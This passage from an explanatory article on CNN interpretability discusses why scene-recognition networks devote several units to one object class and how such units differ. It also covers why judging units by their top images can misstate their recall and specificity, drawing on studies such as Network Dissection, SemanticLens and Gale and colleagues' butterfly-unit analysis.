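The argument can be extended to subtypes. If buildings are the best clue to many scene classes, detecting a building is not enough to distinguish those classes, and a network would benefit from separate responses to skyscrapers, churches and houses. A desk lamp, likewise, suggests an office more than a ceiling lamp does. This is plausible, but the 2014 analysis did not test it, because it combined all units for a class before calculating the correlation. A test would have to calculate the usefulness of each subtype separately and compare it with the number of units for that subtype.

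#### Changing the task

Retraining provides more direct evidence, because it changes the task while starting from the same units. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues continued training a Places365 AlexNet on ImageNet, several units that had responded to other things became dog detectors. When an ImageNet network was retrained on Places, which has scene classes such as pasture and corral, two dog units came to respond to horses and cows. A unit for white dogs came to respond to waterfalls.

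The new task therefore affects which classes have many units, as the usefulness explanation predicts, but it does not completely determine the allocation. In the network retrained from Places to ImageNet, 135 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their concept, and 139 did in the network retrained from ImageNet to Places. Both retrained networks were almost as accurate as networks trained on the new task from scratch.

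Units that changed concept also tended to move to one that looked similar. Of the 117 that changed between ImageNet and Places, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with similar colours. Another 13 moved to a similar type of object, and only 8 showed no clear resemblance. A unit's final concept thus depends partly on its earlier one, and the random patterns that units respond to at the start of ordinary training may have a similar influence.

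#### Airplanes and kitchens

The airplane units in ResNet are hard to explain by usefulness. Airplanes are an obvious clue to only a few of the 365 scene classes, such as runway and hangar, yet no other object class has as many units. The labelling method may be part of the reason, because airplanes have a compact, distinctive outline, which makes a high IoU easier to reach than for buildings that fill half the picture. The 0.84 comes from human labels on a much smaller network, and it may not hold for ResNet with automatic labels.

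A network can also have several units for one object class when it has no scene classes to tell apart. Bau and colleagues (2020) examined a generator, a network that produces images instead of classifying them, trained only on photographs of kitchens. Many of its units matched "oven", and many matched "chair". These objects are relevant to the generator's task because it has to draw them, but their value for distinguishing scene classes can't explain why they have so many units.

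### One filter as one template

Another explanation is that a single filter may not be able to match every object in a class. Its output is a weighted sum of its input, so the weights act as a template, and the output is high when the input resembles that template. Desk lamps and ceiling lamps, for example, may be too different for one template to fit both.

The limit follows from the arithmetic. Let *u* be the pattern that a desk lamp produces in the layer below and *v* the pattern that a ceiling lamp produces. Assume that both have length 1 and nothing in common, so that *u*·*v* = 0. Now consider a mixture of the two, *m* = (*u* + *v*)/√2, which also has length 1 but may not correspond to any real lamp. A filter with weights *w* responds to the mixture with

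$$w \cdot m = \frac{w \cdot u + w \cdot v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If the filter's response to each lamp is at least some positive value *t*, its response to the mixture is at least √2·*t*. Any single filter that responds to both lamps above a positive threshold therefore also responds to the mixture above that threshold.

Two filters can detect both lamps and ignore the mixture. If one has the weights *u* and the other *v*, each responds with 1 to the lamp it matches, 0 to the other lamp and 0.71 to the mixture, so a threshold of 0.8 passes only the response to the matching lamp. A later layer can then add the two outputs to respond to lamps in general, or weight them differently if one kind of lamp is a better clue to a particular scene.

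Object detectors from before deep learning had the same problem. Deformable part models, a leading type around 2010, used a mixture of components for each class, such as one for bicycles seen from the side and another for bicycles seen from the front. The detector compared each region of the image with every component and kept the highest score. The designers built in the mixture and chose the number of components. In a scene network, nobody specifies that a class should have several units or how many it should have, and later layers add the units' outputs instead of choosing the highest. Adding the outputs and choosing the highest give much the same result if only one unit usually responds to a given object.

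There is some evidence that later stages do add up several units for one class. Zhou, Bau and Torralba trained a linear classifier to recognise human actions from the outputs of a ResNet that had learned from ImageNet. The classifier's score for an action is a weighted sum of the units' outputs:

$$s = \sum_n w_n x_n$$

Here *x_n* is the output of unit *n*, summed over its activation map, and *w_n* is the classifier's weight for that unit. For "walking the dog", the three units with the largest weights were two dog units and one person unit. If both dog units had carried exactly the same information, using both would have helped the classifier little, though it could still have divided the weight between them. However, this is one example from an object network. In the Places ResNet, the top three units for "picnic area" each responded to something different: plants, grass and fences.

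The template argument's main weakness is that it applies to one filter with a fixed input, while a unit in the last convolutional layer has several layers beneath it. If the fourth layer already has separate filters for desk lamps and ceiling lamps, a single unit in the fifth can add their outputs and respond to both. Some units do combine things that look different. Zhou, Bau and colleagues describe a unit in GoogLeNet, another deep image network, that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to jets and white ellipsoids.

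A deeper network has more layers in which to combine templates, so by the template argument alone it should need fewer units per class in its last convolutional layer. The Places ResNet is far deeper than AlexNet but has more than four times as many units per class. Its last layer is also eight times as wide, which could outweigh any effect of depth. The template argument gives a good reason why a network needs several filters at some point, but not why they stay separate until the last convolutional layer, or why there are six rather than two.

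### Room for duplicates

A network may also have several units for a class because it has more units than it needs. Suppose one lamp unit contributes to the score for "bedroom" with a weight of 1. Two identical units with a weight of 0.5 each would contribute the same amount. The classification error that training reduces would be the same in both cases, so removing the duplicate would not lower it.

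Bau and colleagues tested the effect of width in 2017. They widened the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units and trained the network on Places365. It was about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard AlexNet, but it had many more detectors and they covered many more distinct concepts. Some of the added units therefore responded to concepts that had no unit before, rather than duplicating existing detectors.

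Besides changing the width, the researchers removed the fully connected layers that normally follow the convolutional ones and linked the average of each unit's activation map directly to the scene scores. They compared this network with a standard AlexNet that still had those layers. Some of the increase may come from the direct link, which leaves less processing between a unit and the scene scores.

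Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, added few more unique concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may have reached the limit of what it can separate, or that only a limited number of concepts help classify scenes. Another possibility is that the additional units respond to new subtypes. If a wider layer replaces one lamp unit with separate units for desk lamps and ceiling lamps, and Broden has only the label "lamp" for both, the number of unique detectors stays the same. Either duplicates or finer subtypes could therefore produce the plateau.

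#### How much the airplane units must overlap

The IoU scores limit how many units could detect airplanes without any two being active on the same airplane pixel. A unit's IoU for "airplane" is never higher than the share of all airplane pixels that its active region covers. If no two units were active on the same airplane pixel, these shares would add up to at most 1, and so would the IoU scores. Fewer than 25 units could then have an IoU above 0.04.

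If Freiesleben's figure of 37 is right, the scores add up to more than 37 × 0.04 = 1.48, so the average airplane pixel must lie in the active regions of about one and a half units or more. Some units therefore respond to the same pixels of the same photographs, as duplicates would. This means the 37 units can't all correspond to separate types of airplane, or to separate parts such as noses and tails. They could still correspond to overlapping subtypes, with one unit responding to airplanes seen from the side and another to airplanes on the ground.

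#### Repeated training runs

Bau and colleagues trained the Places AlexNet three more times from different random starting weights. All three networks reached nearly the same accuracy, about 50.0%, and had similar numbers of total and unique detectors. If chance alone determined the number of duplicates, these totals should have varied, so the overall amount of sharing seems to be a stable result of the architecture, the images and the training method. The number of units for each class could still change between runs. One run could have more lamp units and fewer building units than another, so lamps may not get six units every time.

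Changes to the training method had larger effects. Batch normalization, which rescales the outputs of each layer during training, raised accuracy slightly to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors. Without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, accuracy was 49.2% and the network had fewer object detectors and more texture detectors. A network can evidently classify scenes about equally well with quite different numbers of object units, so the task alone does not determine how many units each class gets.

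Units that share a label early in training can also separate later. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found two units that responded to roads at first, but one later became a car unit and the other an airplane unit. Cars and airplanes often stand on roads and runways, so the road response may have been a rough early version of both detectors. Units that still share a label when training ends might never have separated this far, or might have separated into subtypes too fine for the labels to show.

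#### Penalising similar filters

Training can also discourage duplicates directly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, added a penalty for filters that resemble each other. Two filters are orthogonal if multiplying their weights pairwise and adding up the products gives zero, as with the two lamp patterns above. The quantity that training minimises becomes

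$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \,\lVert \mathrm{Conv}(K,K) - I \rVert^2$$

*L*_task is the usual classification error, *K* is the set of filters in a layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Conv(*K*, *K*) compares every filter with every other one at each position where they overlap. *I* is the ideal result, in which each filter matches only itself, and only when unshifted. Earlier methods compared filters only when they were exactly aligned, so they missed any filter that was a copy of another shifted by one cell. Such a copy would respond to the same objects almost everywhere in an image.

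Wang and colleagues first measured how similar the filters in an ordinary 34-layer ResNet are by mapping which pixels of an image each filter's output depended on and correlating the maps. Similarity increased with depth, as the layers grew from 128 to 512 filters, which fits the idea that wide later layers contain redundant units. In the deep layer where they compared training methods, the penalty made the filters less similar.

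The penalty also lowered the error rate on ImageNet from 26.7% to 25.9%. The network improved slightly when training made its filters less alike, so at least some of the similarity was probably not useful. However, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to more stable training, and the network learned to name objects, not scenes.

If most units that share a label are near-duplicates, a penalty of this kind should raise the number of unique detectors relative to the total. It should have much less effect on units for different subtypes, because a desk-lamp filter and a ceiling-lamp filter can be orthogonal and still both be labeled "lamp".

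## How units for the same object class differ

Zhou and colleagues devote only two sentences of their 2014 paper to the claim that the units divide an object class into subtypes. They write that each unit "seems to be selective to a particular appearance of the object" and give the examples of lamp units selective to different types of lamp and people units selective to different scales or activities.

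The evidence is a figure with one row of images per unit. Each row shows the five images that produced the unit's strongest outputs, with the active regions marked. The text doesn't name the types of lamp or the activities, so the desk lamps, ceiling lamps and diners below are illustrative examples.

The claim is that the units respond most strongly to different things and that each responds to little outside its own subtype. Five images per unit are reasonable evidence for the first part but weak evidence for the second.

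### Five kinds of difference

Two units with the same label can be related in at least five ways, and each would produce a different result in a direct comparison of the units.

| Difference between the units | Example | What a comparison should find |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Desk lamps and ceiling lamps | The units are active on different photographs |
| Scale | People close up and people far away | Resizing one photograph shifts the response from one unit to the other |
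| Activity or setting | People eating and people skiing | The response falls when the activity changes but the person's size does not |
| Part | Lampshades and lamp bases | The units are active on the same photographs, in different places |
| Almost none (near-duplicates) | Desk lamps for both units | The units are active on the same photographs, in the same places |

The categories can overlap. A unit could respond only to distant skiers, for instance, which would make it selective for both scale and activity.

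#### Appearance

Units for people can divide the class by features that the 2014 paper doesn't mention. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, searched a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet for units whose top images resemble the concept "person". The two closest matches were a unit for people wearing a hijab and one for people with dark skin. Dreyer and colleagues consider specialised units for subgroups that look different a valid strategy, but they treat it as a possible fairness problem that the unit for dark skin also contributed to the class "steel drum".

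The same study suggests that longer training makes units more specific. A less extensively trained ResNet of the same design used its unit for mop-like textures for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a coat of long white cords, while the better-trained ResNet had a separate unit for the Komondor. This is a single example from two networks, but the number of lamp subtypes with their own units could also depend on when training stops.

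#### Scale

A convolutional layer applies each filter at every position, so one lamp filter can cover lamps on the left and right of a picture. It doesn't apply the filter at several sizes. In conv5, neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart and a filter is three cells tall, so it spans roughly 48 pixels of the picture's height. A distant person 48 pixels tall fits into that span. A person 144 pixels tall covers nine cells, so the same filter receives about a third of the body at a time, which is quite different input. Max pooling helps with small shifts in position, but it can't make a large person match a filter for a small one.

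*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) explains that convolution removes the need to learn copies of a filter for other positions, but networks still learn mirror images and copies that differ in rotation, size or colour. Most of the paper's examples come from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Its early layers contain many rotated copies, and its middle layers contain many mirror-image pairs, such as units for dog snouts pointing left and right. Some dog-head units differ in the length of the snout. The paper also describes units that differ in camera perspective in a network trained on Places365.

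Units that detect the same thing at different scales are usually in different layers. InceptionV1, for example, has units for small circles in early layers and for large circles in later ones, as expected given that receptive fields grow with depth. The nine people units are all in pool5, so if they cover different scales, they depart from this pattern, though the range of sizes may be modest. The measured receptive fields of pool5 units vary by about 20 pixels around an average of 72, so units within the layer could differ somewhat in scale.

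#### Activity and setting

Establishing that a unit responds to an activity is harder, because activities involve objects and places. Suppose all five top images for a unit show people eating in restaurants. The unit might respond to seated people, to the tables and plates in front of them, or only to the combination. If nearly every diner in the collection sits at a table, all three would produce much the same top images. Cutting out the active region may not help, since a region 72 pixels wide can contain both a diner and part of the table.

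Photographs of laid tables without people, and of seated people without tables, would distinguish these possibilities. A unit that responds as strongly to tables without people as to tables with diners is a table unit with a misleading label. A unit that responds to diners but to neither kind of test photograph depends on people and tables appearing together.

Some units depend on a combination of objects. Olah and colleagues found mirror-image pairs of units that respond to a person beside an animal. In one unit in each pair, human detectors in the layer below have positive weights on the left side of the field and negative weights on the right. Other inputs, mostly dog detectors, have the opposite arrangement. The second unit reverses the two sides. "Person" would be an incomplete label for either unit because the animal also raises the output.

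A unit can also depend on the background. Dreyer and colleagues found that a unit they had labelled "long fur" relied on a response to grass in the layer below, and concluded that it encodes long-furred animals on green grass. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the unit with the same number as "Indian person", because ImageNet photographs of oxen often include the farmer. Either one of the numbers is a misprint or "long fur" is only part of what the unit responds to.

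#### Parts and near-duplicates

A unit that detects part of an object can be mistaken for one that detects the whole object at a large scale. Close-up photographs of people show mostly the face, so the images that most activate a face unit will include many close-ups, and an observer may conclude that the unit is tuned to people at a large scale. Covering the face in these photographs would distinguish the two explanations, because a unit tuned to people at that scale should still respond to the shoulders and torso, whereas a face unit should respond much less.

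The top images of near-duplicate units look alike, but so would those of two units that differ in a way the observer overlooks. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes several neurons with very similar responses in a network trained to reconstruct small photographs. According to the paper, the cause of this redundancy is unclear. The network's neurons also don't share weights across positions, as units in a convolutional network do. The result therefore shows that a network can learn near-duplicates without class labels, but not how common they are in scene-recognition networks.

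### Why the top images can mislead

A broadly tuned unit can look narrowly tuned if one subtype produces its highest outputs. Suppose a unit's outputs are normally distributed, with a mean of 10 for desk lamps and 8 for ceiling lamps, and a standard deviation of 2 for both. If the unit counts as active above 5, it is active on 99% of desk lamps and 93% of ceiling lamps, so it detects both kinds well. Yet in a collection with 1,000 of each, its five highest outputs have a better than 80% chance of all coming from desk lamps, and an observer who saw only those five images would call it a desk-lamp unit.

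The mix of images in the collection also affects which ones rank highest. If 90% of the lamps are desk lamps, a unit that responds identically to both types still has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of having only desk lamps in its top five. But the mix can't easily explain why different units have different types of lamp at the top, since the collection is the same for every unit. The 2014 figure is therefore better evidence that the peaks differ than a single row of pictures would be.

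The images that most strongly activate a unit (its top images) can also suggest the wrong feature. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines. Many of one unit's top images showed clocks, because the rim of a clock contains a curve at the orientation that unit responds to.

Researchers still often judge units by a short list of images. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), a vision-language model classifies each unit as responding to one visual feature or to several unrelated ones. The model receives the 20 images, out of 50,000, that activate the unit most, along with maps of where the unit was active. Its instructions include a warning that different objects can share a feature such as stripes, which should prevent some errors like the clock error. But 20 images are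 0.04% of the collection, so this procedure can't reveal what a unit responds to more weakly.

#### Sampling the whole range of outputs

To find out how narrow a unit's tuning is, researchers need images from its whole range of outputs. Cammarata and colleagues did this for one curve unit. They divided its outputs into bins and drew the same number of images from each bin, including bins below zero. (The researchers recorded the values before negative totals became zero.) Cammarata then sorted more than 800 of these images by hand, without seeing the unit's outputs, into four groups:

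- curves at the expected orientation;
- imperfect curves, for example ones that were too flat;
- curves more than 45 degrees away from the expected orientation;
- images without a curve.

Strong responses came reliably from curves, responses near zero mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative responses from curves at the wrong orientation. But the unit was active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the researchers weighted each output by its contribution to the unit's average, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. They attribute the rest to noise and to labelling errors, including subtle curves that a person misses. Even a unit with such clear tuning looks more selective in the images that activate it most strongly than in its typical responses.

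Another experiment in the study tested how the curve units differ. The researchers took images that activated one unit, rotated them step by step, and recorded the outputs of all the curve units. Each unit responded most strongly at a different angle, and as one unit's response faded, the next unit's grew. The units therefore respond to the same feature at different orientations, and together they cover the full range of orientations.

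Researchers could test the 2014 claim about scale with a similar experiment. They could enlarge a photograph of a person step by step and record the outputs of all nine people units. If the units are tuned to different scales, their responses should peak at different sizes. Types of lamp are harder to test this way because no simple change to a photograph turns a desk lamp into a ceiling lamp.

The lowest outputs can also be informative. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes neurons in monkey visual cortex by their most and least activating images. The researchers ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through a model that predicts each neuron's response, because earlier work had found that particular features suppress many of these neurons below their normal firing rate. If a desk-lamp unit's most negative values came from ceiling lamps, the network would be actively separating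 the two types, but if they came from assorted backgrounds, the unit might simply respond less to ceiling lamps.

### Counting responses and overlap

Response rates and overlap can distinguish units with the same label. Suppose we have 100 photographs of desk lamps and 100 of ceiling lamps, and count how many activate each of three units.

| Unit | Active on desk lamps | Active on ceiling lamps | Active in total |
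|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| B | 4 | 70 | 74 |
| C | 78 | 6 | 84 |

With a word list that contains only "lamp", all three units would get that label. The response rates show that A and C are tuned to desk lamps and B to ceiling lamps, but not whether A and C respond to the same desk lamps. Their overlap would show this. It is the number of photographs that activate both units divided by the number that activate at least one.

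Suppose that A and C share 80 photographs, while A and B share 7. The overlaps are then

$$\frac{80}{85+84-80} = \frac{80}{89} \approx 0.90 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{7}{85+74-7} = \frac{7}{152} \approx 0.05$$

A and C look like near-duplicates, and A and B like units for different subtypes.

Two units can overlap substantially merely because both are active on most photographs of the same subtype. The high overlap of 0.90 between A and C should therefore be compared with the overlap expected if they responded independently. If A and C were active on desk lamps independently of each other, they would still share about 62 desk-lamp photographs (80% of 78), and their overlap over all 200 photographs would be about 0.59. For A and B, independent responses within each subtype would give about 7 shared photographs, the same number as in the example.

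Counting photographs also can't distinguish near-duplicate units from units for different parts of the object. Unit A might be active on the shade and unit C on the base of the same desk lamps. Comparing their active regions pixel by pixel can reveal this. The comparison can use the IoU formula that Network Dissection uses to compare a unit's active region with an object's outline. Even if the regions match, only ablation can show whether the network needs both units.

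#### A measure based on response rates

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) turns response rates into a single score. The study examines a network's internal features on images of runways. These features are not single units but come from a sparse code, a second representation in which only a few features are active at a time. The images come from four sources that show the same task, an approach to a runway, in different visual styles. For feature *j* and source *s*, the response rate is

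$$r_j(s) = \frac{n_j(s)}{N(s)}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of samples from source *s*, and $n_j(s)$ is the number of those samples on which the feature is active at all. The score for a feature is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of its rates across the sources divided by their average. Features with a low score respond about equally to all four sources, so the researchers treat them as related to content. They treat features with a high score as related to style.

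The same calculation works for types of lamp. In the invented example, units A, B and C score 0.88, 0.89 and 0.86, while a broad unit that was active on 80 desk lamps and 70 ceiling lamps would score 0.07. The score separates narrow units from broad ones, but it can't replace the overlap, because it is nearly the same for A and B, which respond to different lamps. The study also sets its cut-off at the median score, so about half the features count as stylistic no matter how much the rates vary. A study of lamp units would need a better-justified cut-off.

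#### Redundancy in SemanticLens

Dreyer and colleagues measure redundancy using only each unit's top images, so they don't need subtype labels or a record of which units are active together. Their method, SemanticLens, crops each top image to the relevant region. A model trained on images and text then converts each crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for crops with similar content. The average of a unit's embeddings, ϑ, represents the unit. In the ImageNet experiments, 30 images per unit were enough for a stable average.

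The similarity of two units is the cosine of the angle between their average embeddings. It is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The redundancy of a set of *m* units is the average similarity between each unit and its closest match in the set:

$$I_{\text{red}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max_{j\neq k}\frac{\langle\vartheta_k,\vartheta_j\rangle}{\lVert\vartheta_k\rVert\,\lVert\vartheta_j\rVert}$$

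In the invented example, suppose the similarity is 0.95 for A and C, 0.70 for A and B, and 0.72 for B and C. The similarity to the closest match is then 0.95 for A and C and 0.72 for B, so the redundancy is (0.95 + 0.72 + 0.95)/3 ≈ 0.87. This is high even though only two of the three units are near-duplicates, because the embeddings of desk lamps and ceiling lamps are fairly similar.

Dreyer and colleagues warn that units with similar meanings may have different functions. Units for zebra stripes and boarfish stripes have similar embeddings, but they could play different roles in a network that has to tell the two animals apart. Likewise, an image-and-text model might give two desk-lamp units similar embeddings even if one helps identify offices and the other bedrooms.

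The measure also has the same weakness as top images. The broad unit from the bell-curve example would have almost the same embedding as a true desk-lamp unit, because the top images for both show desk lamps. SemanticLens can compare thousands of units quickly, so it is useful for finding candidates. In the 50-layer ResNet, it found over a hundred units related to dogs. Identifying the near-duplicates among them would still require checking which photographs activate each unit.

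### One unit for several appearances

Some units instead cover several appearances of a class. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) introduced a method to display these appearances separately. It builds on activation maximization, which starts from an image and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise a unit's output, with constraints that keep the image looking natural. Without a target appearance, this process can mix fragments of several, so an image for "bell pepper" might combine red and green peppers unnaturally.

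Nguyen and colleagues tested their method on an AlexNet-type network trained on ImageNet. For a unit in the output layer, it works as follows:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training images of the unit's class.
2. Record the 4,096 outputs of fc7, the layer before the output layer, for each image.
3. Compress these to 50 numbers, then to a position on a two-dimensional map, so that images that are similar to the network lie close together.
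4. Divide the map into 10 clusters.
5. Average the 15 images closest to the centre of each cluster.
6. Start activation maximization from each average image.

The pictures produced for the "grocery store" unit resembled rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. Those for the "bell pepper" unit showed a single red pepper on a white background, groups of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant or on a cutting board. All the pictures for a class activate the same output unit, so the network doesn't need a separate output unit for each colour or viewpoint.

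The starting images influence the result, since a process that begins with an average of green peppers is likely to end with a green pepper. But the method doesn't simply return the clusters it starts with. When the researchers started from images of stuffed or cut-open peppers, the result looked like a whole pepper. They suggest that the network may never have linked the stuffing to the class, or that whole peppers are so common that the process drifts towards them. The researchers set the number of clusters by hand, so ten pictures for a unit are no evidence that it has ten distinct facets.

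Output units are also a special case, because their training labels group all bell peppers together. For each unit in the inner layers, which have no such labels, Nguyen and colleagues started with the 1,000 images or patches that activated it most strongly, drawn from 50,000 validation images. They found no noticeable variety in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the pictures for a unit differed slightly in pose, rotation and colour, and in deeper layers they also differed in scale and the number of objects. For example, one picture showed a close-up of an ostrich's face and another showed two ostriches from afar. A unit in fc6, the first fully connected layer, responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, so "something underwater" may be the best description of what activates it.

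The published examples are hand-picked and come from an object network, so they don't show how common multifaceted units are among the lamp units of Places-CNN. They do show that units in this architecture can combine subtypes even when no label specifies the combination. A claim that a unit is narrowly tuned therefore needs evidence about that unit, because the network's design doesn't guarantee narrow tuning.

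The term "multifaceted" applies both to a unit that responds to several kinds of pepper and to one that responds to unrelated things, such as the InceptionV1 unit for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. SemanticLens measures this difference by dividing a unit's top images into two clusters and subtracting the similarity between the clusters' combined embeddings from 1. A unit for two kinds of lamp should have a lower value than a unit for cats and cars. Because the measure uses only two clusters, it can't show how many facets a unit has.

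#### Dog heads facing left and right

Separate units and multifaceted units can be successive stages of the same computation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced such a case through four layers of InceptionV1. Over three layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right. Through inhibitory connections, a strong response in one pathway lowers the response in the other. In the next step, units add the two pathways together and respond to dog heads facing either way.

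Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". The template argument predicts this arrangement, with separate filters first and then a sum. The weights indicate that InceptionV1 distinguishes left from right, whereas a simpler network could have responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. For example, a unit for a head with a neck gets positive input from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. The units that combine the pathways also have different spatial weights for each direction, so that the snouts end up at the same point.

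This evidence is stronger than a row of top images because it includes the connections that produce each response. But it describes a single circuit in an object-recognition network that has to tell many dog breeds apart. The researchers also note that some information about eyes, fur and snouts reaches the later head units without passing through the left and right pathways. They had not yet tested their account by editing the weights.

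*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) found related features in the same network, including some for animals in specific poses, animals in a specific part of the image, body parts and particular dog breeds. The method trains a second network to re-express a layer's outputs as a larger set of features, so these features are directions rather than single units. The paper gives examples rather than counts, but they suggest that tuning to pose isn't limited to the left- and right-facing heads.

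Places-CNN could combine its lamp units in a similar way. A unit in fc6, the fully connected layer that pool5 feeds into, would respond to lamps in general if it had positive weights from all six lamp units. Zhou and colleagues don't report the weights between these layers, so it isn't known whether such a unit exists or whether the lamp units mostly influence different scene classes.

#### Small and large versions of a feature

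Networks can combine scales as well as poses. In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) studied an 18-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. Each block of a ResNet adds its input to the output of its convolutions, channel by channel. A channel could therefore respond to a small version of a feature in the input and a large version in the convolutions' output, and the sum would respond to both.

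Longon used activation maximization to make one image for each channel before the convolutions and another for the same channel after them. A channel counted as scale-invariant if enlarging the first image raised the response after the convolutions and if the final sum's responses to the two images were within a factor of 1.5 of each other. In one middle block 23 channels met both conditions, and in a later block 46 did, about 18% of the channels in each. Two other blocks had only a few such channels, and the rest had none.

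The top natural images gave some support. In the examples shown, the nine images that most strongly activated a channel before the convolutions did not overlap with the nine for the same channel after them. The top images for the sum were often a mixture of both sets and some new images. The first two sets may show the same feature at two sizes, though someone who compared only those sets might conclude that the channel had switched to a different feature.

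Longon calls the findings tentative. The two conditions rely on synthetic images, and replacing the outputs of the scale-invariant channels with their averages caused little additional loss of accuracy on enlarged photographs. The features he describes are also fairly simple, such as cylinders, curves and a spotted texture, so the study doesn't show that networks combine small and large people in this way.

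## Whether a unit tuned to one appearance detects its class

A unit that responds only to desk lamps can have only lamps among its top images. Whether it is a lamp detector depends on how it responds to other kinds of lamps and to the far more numerous photographs without lamps. Zhou and colleagues call such units object detectors. In 2020, Gale and colleagues tested units in several networks and concluded that image classifiers of this kind learn no object detectors in their hidden layers, the layers between input and output. The two groups disagree largely because they counted different errors.

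### Hits, misses and false alarms

We can count a unit as active on a photograph when its output exceeds some threshold. For the class "lamp", every photograph then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it contains a lamp and whether the unit is active.

| | Unit active | Unit inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph with a lamp | Hit | Miss |
| Photograph without a lamp | False alarm | Correct rejection |

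Recall is the share of lamp photographs on which the unit is active. Specificity is the share of the other photographs on which it stays inactive, and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. Informedness combines them:

$$\text{informedness} = \text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

A perfect unit scores 1. A unit that is active on every photograph has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it scores 0. A unit that fires at random also scores 0. Precision is hits divided by the sum of hits and false alarms. The top-image precision of 2014 is roughly the precision at a threshold so high that only 60 images exceed it.

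We can't measure recall from those 60 images. Imagine 200,000 photographs, 6,000 of them with lamps, and two units whose top 60 all show lamps. At a lower threshold, one unit is active on 5,400 of the lamp photographs and the other on 600. Their recalls are 90% and 10%, but both have a top-image precision of 100%. Counting the lamps in the top 60 doesn't give recall either, because even a perfect unit would find only 60 of the 6,000 that way.

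*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates the problem with an example in which a unit is active on pets and the six pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" fits all three pictures that activate the unit, so a rater who sees only those would accept it as readily as "pet". But the unit is active on only half of the animals. (The paper calls this fraction precision rather than recall, because it treats the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.) The two labels differ in IoU, which is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal".

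Measuring recall properly is expensive because people must also label images on which the unit is inactive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that checking one label for one unit over a whole dataset with three raters costs about $600. They reduced the cost by showing raters mostly images on which the unit was strongly active and an image-and-text model predicted the concept, then reweighting the answers to correct for the selection.

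Human labeling errors also matter more for rare classes. Oikarinen and colleagues found that raters on Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". If 100 of 10,000 photographs show a lamp, a single rater with that error rate would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark 1,287 others, so some of a unit's apparent errors could be the rater's.

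### The butterfly unit

Gale and colleagues used ImageNet's own labels instead of collecting new ones. They ran its 1.3 million training photographs through an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and kept the 721,536 that the network classified correctly. They then examined 233 of the 256 units in conv5 and, in the fully connected layers, 2,738 units in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7. A fully connected unit produces one number for the whole image instead of an activation map. Dropping the misclassified photographs probably makes the units look somewhat better than they are, since the units may also have responded wrongly to some of those photographs.

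Their main example is unit 1199 in fc6. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show Monarch butterflies, so its precision is 0.98, well above the 0.75 that Zhou and colleagues required. But the collection contains 1,241 Monarch images, so a threshold that admits only the top 60 misses 95% of them.

The 5% recall mostly reflects the threshold, which admits only 60 images and so limits any unit's recall to 60/1,241, or 4.8%. The butterfly unit gets 59 of the 60 possible hits. The spread of its outputs is better evidence against it as a monarch detector. Monarch photographs produce outputs from 0 to 95, and 72 of them (5.8%) produce exactly 0.

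The unit's maximum informedness is 0.82. At the threshold that gives this value, its recall must be at least 82%, because specificity can't exceed 1, and at most about 94%, because the unit gives zero output for some Monarchs. Unit 3290, another Monarch unit, had the highest informedness in the study, at 0.91, so both units detect most Monarchs at a suitable threshold.

No unit separated its class completely from the rest. Gale and colleagues calculated the share of a class's images that rank above every image from any other class. The highest share was 8%, for a unit in fc7 with a top-image precision of 0.97. This test is strict, because a single mislabelled photograph near the top of the ranking can sharply lower the score. But the results were similar when the researchers allowed 5% of the images above the threshold to come from other classes.

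Gale and colleagues also asked volunteers to interpret images made by activation maximization, which generates pictures to raise a unit's output. Each volunteer saw panels of 100 generated images and said whether the images in each panel had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of volunteers answered yes for only 4.3% of conv5 units (about 11 of 256), compared with 59.3% of output units. For one conv5 unit, everyone saw an object and the common answer was "dogs". The photograph that activated this unit most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class that activated it most on average was "monitor".

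The 4.3% is far below the share of object units that people found in Places-CNN, but the two figures measure different things. Generated images can be harder to recognise than photographs, and this network was trained to recognise objects rather than scenes. The dog-and-monitor unit is more useful evidence because it shows that a unit's peak and average activations can suggest different classes.

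### What the 99% false-alarm figure measures

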